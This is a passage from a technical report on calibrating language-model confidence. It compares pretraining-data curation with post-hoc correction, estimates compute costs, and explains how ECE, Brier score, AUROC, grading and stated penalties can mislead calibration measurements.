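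Ordinary test scores overstate how well an estimator transfers to a new checkpoint. A model that knows a common fact early in training usually still knows it later, and obscure facts often stay unknown. An estimator can therefore score well on the new checkpoint by recognizing easy questions, without detecting anything about what that checkpoint knows.

To control for this, Wang and colleagues built *contrast sets* of questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers wrongly. A confidence that depends only on the question cannot be right for both. Since exactly one of the two answers is right, they also adjusted the two confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$ to add up to 1:

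$$p_1' = \frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}$$

If the two checkpoints are 80% and 60% confident, for example, the adjusted figures are 73% and 27%. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA, first for all questions and then for the contrast sets:

| Source of confidence | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.880, 0.748 | 0.834, 0.806 | 0.860, 0.688 |
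| Adapter trained on the tested checkpoints | 0.890, 0.795 | 0.901, 0.840 | 0.898, 0.827 |
| Agreement among the tested checkpoint's answers | 0.884, 0.733 | 0.897, 0.823 | 0.903, 0.808 |
| Agreement at an earlier checkpoint, copied over | 0.832, 0.500 | 0.829, 0.500 | 0.846, 0.500 |

The last row shows that the usual score, AUROC over all questions, can be misleading. The copied figures do not depend on the new model, yet their AUROC is above 0.8 over all questions and at chance on the contrast sets.

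The old adapters detected some changes in knowledge, but not reliably. For Olmo 3 32B, the old adapter's AUROC on the contrast set was 0.688, below the 0.712 from always trusting the later checkpoint more. That rule works only because later checkpoints are usually more accurate, and it fails whenever a model forgets something. Training one adapter on several early checkpoints helped, most of all for Marin, where AUROC on the contrast set rose from 0.642 to 0.806.

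Adapters transferred much better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. An adapter trained on Olmo 3 7B at 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, nearly as good as the 0.885 of one trained on the finished model. When the adapter trained on the finished model was applied to the 10% checkpoint, AUROC fell to 0.671, but developers only need transfer to later checkpoints. Wang and colleagues suggest that features present early in training tend to survive, while an adapter trained late relies on features that did not exist earlier.

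A separate judge model also has this problem. Wang and colleagues tested one based on Qwen3-8B and trained to predict whether other models' answers were right. It matched the best adapters on Olmo 3 7B but did worse than them on the two stronger models, apparently because it could answer fewer of the questions than those models could. A fixed judge may therefore get worse as the models it judges improve.

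These results mainly concern discrimination, so an estimator could still rank answers well on the new model but need a new temperature. They also concern base models, and post-training may change a model's internal features in other ways. The evidence from Ni and colleagues on post-training is fairly good. When they moved CoCal between three stages of the same reinforcement learning run, ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. CoCal also improved the confidence of models trained with DCPO, but its benefit was inconsistent on later RLCR models, which write an extra analysis of their confidence. All of these models started from the same Qwen3-8B, so they are more closely related than most successive commercial releases.

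Moving to a different developer's model is a larger change. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a predictor that watches a coding agent and stops the run once success or failure seems nearly certain. Cao used data from ten models working on the same 500 programming tasks and tested the predictor on agents left out of its training. Calibration did not fail everywhere, but two errors persisted through every check on these data. The median gap between confidence and results was 14 points in predicting GPT-5 mini's successes and 11 points in predicting Claude Opus 4.6's failures. A test on a second set of tasks did not reproduce either error. An average over many agents would have hidden both, so a developer should check a predictor on each new agent before relying on it.

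### Whether broader pretraining data would help

None of these experiments compared different choices of pretraining data, although the Olmo 3 and Marin checkpoints used by Wang and colleagues differ in how much text they were trained on. The claim that curation helps calibration hold when the questions or the model change is therefore an inference.

The inference starts from the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts that models are calibrated on questions that resemble their training data. If the pretraining text covers more subjects, languages and formats, more of users' questions resemble it. When a model is fine-tuned on mathematics, by contrast, almost all other questions are unlike the fine-tuning data.

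Results on SimpleQA give this argument some support. None of the methods that Finlay and colleagues trained on mathematics worked on it, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on it without any calibration training. However, Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence from sampled replies rather than a stated number, and their prompts included examples from the same question set. The comparison suggests that a base model's calibration can extend to hard, obscure questions, but it doesn't show that a better choice of text would extend it further.

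Ravanbakhsh and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing C4 and Dolma on passages newer than either corpus. But the broader corpus, Dolma, had only a tiny advantage, and it concerned single tokens rather than answers.

Calibration gained through data curation may not hold when the questions or the model change. Zucchet and colleagues found overconfidence about unfamiliar people even on questions of a familiar form, so covering a type of question in the training data is not enough. Training text can't include future events, although records of past elections or matches could teach a model how often favorites lose. Post-training can then undo whatever calibration the data provided. A filter's effects can also reverse as models grow, so a filter that helps a small model might not help a large one.

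If a filter removes most of the text on a subject, a temperature fitted on other questions would not reveal any resulting loss of calibration. Researchers could test for such a loss using the DataDecide models trained without code or Reddit posts. They could fit one temperature to each model on general questions, then compare the models' ECEs on questions about the subject whose text was missing. If the difference remained after refitting the temperatures on 50 labelled examples from that subject, removing the text would have harmed calibration in a way that this small refit can't correct.

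## What each approach costs

Choosing pretraining data requires processing the text and training models to find out whether the choice helped. Correcting confidence after training takes far less work at the start, but some methods add computation to every later answer.

### Filtering and rewriting text

Filtering even a very large corpus can take little compute. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a 70-billion-parameter model grade 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. Running the small model over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia H100 processor), or one GPU-hour per 2.5 billion tokens.

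Rewriting is slower because a language model has to generate the new text token by token. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers. The model produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or 33 million tokens per GPU-hour. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU-hours. Using the larger model may waste money, since with most prompts, models above about 1 billion parameters did not produce better training text.

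Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, compare filtering and rewriting on the same 40 billion tokens. They count arithmetic operations, using the rule that a model needs about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes:

$$C_{\text{processing}} \approx 2N(D_{\text{in}} + D_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the text and averaged its accuracy over 11 benchmarks:

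| Processing | Operations, in units of 10¹⁸ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.6% |
| Filter | 52 | 38.9% |
| Filter, then rewrite in one pass | 824 | 38.6% |
| Filter, then clean and rewrite in three stages | 1,236 | 39.6% |
| DataOrchestra, which chooses the steps for each passage | 782 | 40.0% |

Filtering alone achieved about half of DataOrchestra's gain with 7% of the compute. Rewriting everything in one pass used 16 times as much compute as filtering and did slightly worse.

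None of these studies measured calibration, and accuracy may be a poor guide to it here. When Huang and colleagues used REWIRE's prompt with a smaller model, the rewrites lost information and introduced errors more often than those from the other methods. Models trained on these rewrites still did well on some knowledge benchmarks. A developer who chose a rewriting method by benchmark accuracy could end up with more false statements in the training text, and a model may learn to be confident in them.

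### Finding out whether a choice helped

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as reading, because the model also has to work out how to adjust its weights. The usual estimate for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens is

$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens, the larger size that Fan and colleagues report, takes 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 20,000 times as many.

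*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives figures that convert operations into GPU-hours. Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens took 1,536 hours on H100s. By the formula, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour, and the paper's 8-billion-parameter model ran at nearly the same rate. The small model above would then take about 310 GPU-hours and the large one about 6.3 million:

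| Task | H100 GPU-hours | Share of the large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 | 0.1% |
| Write 486 billion tokens with a 1.7B model | 14,700 | 0.2% |
| Train FineWeb's trial models | 80,000 | 1.3% |
| Write 400 billion tokens with a 70B model | 352,000 | 5.6% |
| Train a 70B model on 15 trillion tokens (estimate) | 6,300,000 | 100% |

A developer could test 200 data mixtures on the 1-billion-parameter model for 1% of the cost of the large run, but the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

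Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 trial models of 1.7 billion parameters. They usually trained each model on 28 billion tokens to test a filter, and on 350 billion for some tests of duplicate removal and to confirm results. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different random samples and starting weights to reduce the effect of chance on the comparison. The trials took 13 times as much compute as running the educational filter over the whole corpus.

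Smaller teams often lack the resources for such repeats. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) continued a model's pretraining on one unfiltered and two filtered sets of Romanian web text. Each run took 584 to 656 GPU-hours, and the team did each only once because of limited resources.

The missing experiment on calibration would take a moderate amount of compute. Training three models of the larger size on each of Fan and colleagues' nine mixtures would take about 8,400 GPU-hours, or four times that if their models were in fact trained on 210 billion tokens. Researchers could start with even less, because Penedo and colleagues released all their trial models. Within each experiment, the models differ only in their data, sampling and starting weights, and testing one on 1,000 short questions would take seconds of GPU time. The questions would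 have to be easy, since even the model trained on educational text for 350 billion tokens scored only 37% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

### When curation only speeds up training

A trial that is too short can also mislead. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes two benefits of curation: *advancement*, where the model ends up better however long training continues, and *acceleration*, where it reaches the same level with less data.

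They argue that curation can help only if the uncurated training data differs from the target, meaning the text or tasks the developer cares about, in a way that curation can correct. If there is no difference, the training loss and the target loss are the same function, so a model that fully minimizes the training loss also minimizes the target loss, and no other data can lower it further.

To detect a difference before paying for curation, they propose a diagnostic that needs only one uncurated training run. For a single training set and a single target it is

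$$\Delta = \bigl|(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{train}}) - (L^{\text{ref}}_{\text{target}} - L^{\text{ref}}_{\text{train}})\bigr|$$

where $L$ is the loss of the uncurated model and $L^{\text{ref}}$ that of a reference model trained on other data. The second bracket allows for one text being harder to predict than the other. If the model's losses are 3.0 on the target and 2.6 on its training data, and the reference model's are 3.3 and 3.2, then $\Delta$ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

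Wang and colleagues tested this on 160-million-parameter models trained on seven kinds of text. They compared equal shares of each kind with mixtures from five optimization methods. The table gives perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better:

| Situation | Δ | Equal shares | Optimized mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target matches the training data | 0.076 | 19.7 | 19.7 to 20.2 |
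| Target is a kind of text missing from the training data | 0.468 | 49.2 | 40.2 to 41.1 |
| Scarce data, with some kinds repeated | 0.649 | 28.6 | 26.0 to 28.2 |

In the first situation, one optimized mixture was ahead by 3.5 points partway through training, but the lead was gone by the end. A developer who stopped the trial while the mixture was ahead would have wrongly expected a better final model. Faster learning still saves money if the developer stops training sooner.

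These results concern loss and accuracy, but the same condition probably applies to calibration. Base models are usually calibrated on familiar kinds of questions, so curation has little to fix when there is no gap. But $\Delta$ can also be close to zero because the training text and the target text share a misconception, so developers would need target text with verified answers to use the diagnostic for calibration.

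### Labels and fine-tuning

Post-hoc correction needs very little compute. Running 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 70 billion × 500,000 = 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than 1/4,000 of the operations in the small trial run above. Fitting a temperature to the results adds almost nothing.

The labels may well cost more, except in mathematics, where a program can usually check the answers. If an expert needs three minutes to check an answer, 1,000 answers take 50 hours and 50 answers take 2.5 hours. DACA needs no labels, only a second pass through a base model.

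Reinforcement learning costs more than post-hoc correction but far less than pretraining. Wang and colleagues, the team behind CalibSFT, timed it alongside RLCR, the reward for accurate confidence that Damani and colleagues introduced. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on eight Nvidia B20Z processors:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| RLCR alone | 127 |
| Sampling 50 replies to each training question for CalibSFT | 147 |
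| CalibSFT fine-tuning | 9 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 122 |

CalibSFT takes more GPU-hours than RLCR when sampling is included, though the paper emphasizes that the fine-tuning alone takes only 6.9% as many. Using both methods takes 278 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR alone. Sampling ten replies instead of 50 reduces the combined total to about 163. In a separate test, a model fine-tuned on ten-reply targets had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.799 for the standard version. A developer can also reuse the samples when trying other rewards.

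Smaller models need less hardware but not necessarily less time. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model took between 20 hours and three days on part of one H100, and testing took up to three days per dataset.

For a developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning, adding a confidence term to the reward requires almost no extra computation, although it makes every reply somewhat longer.

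### Paying again for every answer

Estimating a model's confidence by sampling 50 replies takes about 50 generations for every question, for as long as the model is in use. A server can generate the replies in parallel so that users don't have to wait 50 times as long, but this doesn't reduce the compute required.

In CalibSFT, sampling 50 replies to each of roughly 40,000 training problems took longer than the whole RLCR run. At that rate, sampling to estimate confidence takes more total time than RLCR training once users have asked roughly 35,000 questions of similar length.

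Other methods add much less computation to each answer. A fitted temperature adds a division, CoCal adds a pass through a small network, and BASC needs no extra replies once it is fitted. The first version of Tan and colleagues' method needs more computation because a developer has to keep the base model running as well. Stated confidence adds a few tokens, or more if the model also outputs an explanation of its uncertainty.

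Better confidence estimates can also reduce running costs by helping a system decide when to use a more expensive model. Wang and colleagues had their 8-billion-parameter model answer when confident and pass other questions to a stronger model, allowing a loss of up to 2 percentage points in accuracy. With RLCR alone, the model passed on 45.9% of questions and the system saved 23% of tokens. Using CalibSFT first reduced the share passed on to 39.2% and increased the token savings to 36%. Accuracy was 82.5%, almost the same as when every question went to the stronger model.

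### Who can use each method

Access limits the choice as much as price does:

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data | Control over pretraining |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | The model's weights, or a service that trains them |
| CoCal | The model's internal states |
| Merging with the base model | The weights of both versions |
| Temperature scaling, DACA | Probabilities for the possible answers |
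| Platt scaling of stated confidence, agreement between samples | Only the model's replies |

Users of a closed model can only correct its outputs. If the provider hides token probabilities, users have to rely on the confidence stated in the model's replies or pay for several replies to the same question. They also have to pay for new labels if a model update makes their correction inaccurate. People who run an open model can fine-tune it as well, but changing its pretraining data would require training a new model.

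A developer can spread the compute used for curation over every later use of the model. Filtering FineWeb for educational text and training FineWeb's trial models took about 86,000 GPU-hours. Over a billion questions, that is 0.3 GPU-seconds per question, compared with about 13 for sampling 50 replies from the 8-billion-parameter model (on different processors). This comparison assumes that curation would provide equally good confidence estimates, which no experiment has shown. But developers already build filters and train trial models to improve accuracy, so measuring those models' calibration would take very little extra compute.

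## Why calibration is hard to measure

Testing a model's calibration takes little compute, but the result depends on which scoring metric researchers use, how many questions the test has, how hard those questions are, and how researchers grade the answers.

### What a low error can hide

The model described earlier gave 60 answers with 0.9 confidence and 40 with 0.6. Stating 0.69 for all 100 answers gave an ECE of 0 and a slightly better Brier score (0.214 against 0.222), but an AUROC of only 0.5. The original confidence scores are more useful to someone with time to check 40 answers, because checking the 40 low-confidence answers finds 16 of the 31 mistakes, while checking 40 at random finds about 12.

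The Brier score rewards true probabilities, but the more useful of two imperfect forecasts can still get a worse score. Here the model's overconfidence adds 0.0135 to its score, where lower is better, and its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones subtracts only 0.0054.

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* describes a useful check, the *skill score*, which compares a Brier score with that of the constant forecast. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) also points out that a low Brier score is easier to get when accuracy is very high or very low. For accuracy $p$,

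$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{p(1-p)}$$

The model in the example has a skill of −0.04. A Brier score of 0.10 is good for a model with 60% accuracy (skill 0.58), but for a model with 95% accuracy it is much worse than the score of a constant forecast (skill −1.1).

A highly accurate model can also have a low ECE without ever expressing doubt. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.03, which is lower than that of most of the corrected models in earlier sections.

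AUROC has a different weakness. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each. Then they scored forecasters that never look at the answer:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's true success rate | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 100% or 0%, drawn at random using that rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
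| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first forecaster does well on all three scores but assigns the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Xia and colleagues therefore also measure whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. Of the ten methods they tested on 11 models, most gave steady confidence when only the wording changed but did poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings. The measure needs no answer key, but it therefore counts any change in confidence, even one in the wrong direction.

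### Bins and chance

ECE depends on how researchers group answers into bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.62 confidence, of which 52 are right, and 100 with 0.68 confidence, of which 78 are right. With ten equal bins, all 200 fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10.

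Studies differ in how they bin answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, then repeats the calculation with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses 15 bins. Its Brier score also sums the squared errors over all the answer options. A uniform guess among four options scores 0.75 by that formula and 0.19 by the one in this report, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

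More bins reveal more errors, but they leave fewer answers in each, and chance then creates gaps where none exist. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and $n$ questions fall in a bin where its confidence and true accuracy are both $p$. The average gap between confidence and measured accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

If a model has a 0.7 chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, its observed accuracy will differ from 0.7 by about 0.08 on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts gaps in either direction as errors, so they don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated model with 20 such questions in every bin will have an ECE of about 0.08 on average. With 100 questions per bin, the figure is still 0.037.

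This bias favors uninformative models. On 1,000 questions, a calibrated model that states 0.7 confidence every time puts all its answers in one bin and has a measured ECE of about 0.01, while one that spreads its confidence evenly over ten bins has about 0.03. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE between methods therefore mean little on small tests.

Smooth ECE, the moving-average version that Nakkiran and colleagues used on base models, is one response to the problem of bins:

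$$\text{smooth ECE} = \int \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K(t - \hat{p}_i)\,(y_i - \hat{p}_i) \right| dt$$

where $K$ is a bell curve (adjusted near 0 and 1) that gives nearby answers more weight. A small change in confidence can push an answer across the edge of a bin and make ordinary ECE jump, while smooth ECE changes gradually. In the example with 0.62 and 0.68, a width of 0.05 gives 0.045, between the two binned results.

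Smoothing still requires a choice of width, and it can't make up for a lack of data. On a test of only 20 questions, all answered with 0.7 confidence, a calibrated model's smooth ECE again averages 0.08. A constant forecast can still score 0. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes the charts that accompany smooth ECE for leaving out how informative the forecasts are. The charts by Nakkiran and colleagues partly address this by plotting the spread of confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

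### Hard tests and easy tests

A model can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. Suppose its average confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy from test to test. If it is 50% confident on a test where it scores 30%, it will be 70% confident where it scores 70%, and 80% confident where it scores 90%. It is overconfident by 20 points on the first test, its average confidence matches its accuracy on the second, and it is underconfident by 10 points on the third.

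For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis in advance and asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and on spotting false answers, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

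These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

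where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$ and $q_i$ the chance of dying at that age. Because the researchers compare confidence with a probability instead of a single outcome, chance affects the results much less.

With a margin of one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%. Some models adjusted to difficulty much better than others:

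| Models | Average probability of being right | Average confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

A value near 1 in the last column means that confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. The best possible average is 56.8%, so all the models guessed about equally well, and differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in ECE. Reasoning may not be why the reasoning models did better, since they also differ from the other models in size and age.

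LifeEval covers a single unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 replies across the whole study because they had not planned how to score answers like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". This removed some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

The same effect makes scores on very hard benchmarks difficult to interpret. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, while every reported accuracy was below 30%. A model that is always 95% confident but right 20% of the time has an ECE of 0.75. With the same confidence on a test where it was right 90% of the time, its ECE would be 0.05.

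### Deciding which answers are right

Every score so far requires knowing which answers are right. For free-form answers, a program often decides this by comparing the answer with a reference, for example by counting shared words and accepting anything above a threshold. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how mistakes in this step can change which confidence method looks best.

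Random grading mistakes pull AUROC toward 0.5 but don't favor any method. Mistakes are worse when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score, such as answer length, because they can favor one method over another. Suppose a score depends only on length, and is high for short answers and low for long ones. On 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, with half of each group short, its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 long correct answers, 50 of the 80 answers it accepts are short, compared with 50 of the 120 it rejects. The measured AUROC rises to 0.60, although the score still contains no information about correctness.

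Confidence scores and grading measures can both be biased against long answers. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and common word-overlap measures penalize extra words. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of grading across four models, four datasets and eight confidence methods, and found that the ranking of the confidence methods changed with the grader. Using answer length alone as the confidence score was competitive under several word-overlap and similarity measures, but came last when a language model did the grading.

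Language-model graders also agreed best with human checks of 450 answers, but they have biases. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the confidence, it may make the same mistake in both tasks. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

Grading mistakes affect ECE too. In the example, the grader's mistakes lower measured accuracy from 50% to 40%, so a perfectly calibrated model would appear overconfident by 10 percentage points.

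### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Scoring hedges takes another step, because "probably" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. One solution is to assign each phrase the accuracy of the answers in which a model uses it. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong et al., 2025) did this for seven models and seven datasets. The average calibration error was 8.2% on new questions from the same dataset. On other datasets it was 17.7%, slightly worse than the 16.6% for confidence the models stated as a number.

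Part of this instability comes from differences in difficulty between datasets. If a model uses "probably" the same way on an easy test and a hard one, its "probably" answers will be right less often on the hard one. The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase did rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy. But difficulty alone would leave the phrases ranked by accuracy in much the same order, and the correlation between their rankings on different datasets averaged only 0.21.

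Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared hedges with the agreement among a model's sampled answers instead of the answers' accuracy. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the meaning of a hedge again changed between tasks. The ranking of hedges looked more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the models, but this included answers with no hedge. Without those answers, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so for these two models the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge.

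Researchers can also score a hedge by how it sounds to people. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. A small model trained on some of these ratings came within about 7 points of the average human rating on other sentences. GPT-5, given a prompt that earlier studies had used to score decisiveness, was off by about 17 points. An error that large matters for studies like the one by Eikema and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to judge how certain their models sounded.

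Human ratings are a less reliable standard for calibration than they seem. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence and kept only 12,762. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others probably came from people who understood the phrase they were rating differently, and a calibration score based on the average doesn't reflect that disagreement.

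### When the prompt invites a refusal

How often a model declines to answer also depends on the prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems whose answer was always "true" or "false". When the researchers added "unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects, the extra option had little effect.

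Replacing "unknown" with an unrelated word such as "cerulean" had nearly the same effect. Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the form of abstention without being truly uncertain. When the option was removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abandoned, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect was stronger after instruction tuning, though the difference mostly disappeared in larger models.

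The figures also support a more favorable reading, because the models declined mostly harder questions. Accuracy was about 79% without the extra option, and about 91% on the questions the models still answered when they had it. One model explained that it was using "cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which is a reasonable way to interpret a nonsensical third option. Whether a model should decline a question it has a 66% chance of getting right depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which the prompt did not specify.

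### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as 0, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. They argue that developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, and so keep selecting models that guess.

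Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although o4-mini gave far more wrong answers. It was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer most of the rest.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

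$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering at 70% confidence scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Terven and colleagues use the same incentive as a training reward. If an examiner doesn't disclose the penalty, a model has to guess how cautious to be.

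To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The table gives the average score per question, before and after adding this check:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
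| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but with a penalty of 1 it helped every model. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

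Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the prompt states that there is no penalty. But in that case they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. This makes the result weaker evidence that a stated rule alone removes the conflict between accuracy and caution.

Stated penalties test whether a model acts on its uncertainty, which ECE doesn't measure. But users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, the scoring doesn't allow for hedged answers, and a few thresholds give less detail than a full set of confidence figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose adding a calibration score beside each benchmark's main result, which they consider compatible with stated penalties.

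### Comparing better data with later correction

These problems become worse when the aim is to compare choosing pretraining data with correcting confidence later, because the studies of each measured different things:

| Study | What changed | Confidence | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Pretraining mixture | Probability of an answer option | Correlation across benchmarks |
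| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Pretraining corpus | Probability of each token | Reduction in loss |
| Miao and Kearns | Repetition of facts | Probability of whole statements | Share of false statements |
| Luo and colleagues (DACA) | Temperature after training | Probability of an answer option | ECE |
| Damani and colleagues | Reinforcement learning reward | Stated number | ECE, Brier score, AUROC |

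There is no way to convert one of these measures into another. Even for a single model, the kind of confidence can matter more than the training method. Tao and colleagues measured GPT-5-mini's confidence in four ways:

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC | Natural Questions: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an ordinary answer | 0.484, 0.759 | 0.254, 0.543 |
| Wording after a request to hedge | 0.342, 0.808 | 0.211, 0.602 |
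| Stated number | 0.289, 0.808 | 0.322, 0.739 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.260, 0.726 | 0.133, 0.708 |

On Natural Questions, confidence stated as a number has the worst ECE but the best AUROC. The two metrics cover different sets of answers, because Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence for AUROC and left them out of ECE.

Changes in accuracy also make calibration hard to compare between models. Temperature scaling changes only a model's confidence, so any change in ECE comes from that adjustment, but new pretraining data changes the model's answers as well. If a better filter raises accuracy from 60% to 70% in a model that always states 90% confidence, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although the model is no better at recognizing its mistakes. Researchers could separate the two effects by also comparing the models on questions that both get right or both get wrong. Accuracy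 is equal on these questions, so any difference in ECE comes from confidence, but the comparison leaves out questions that only one model gets right.
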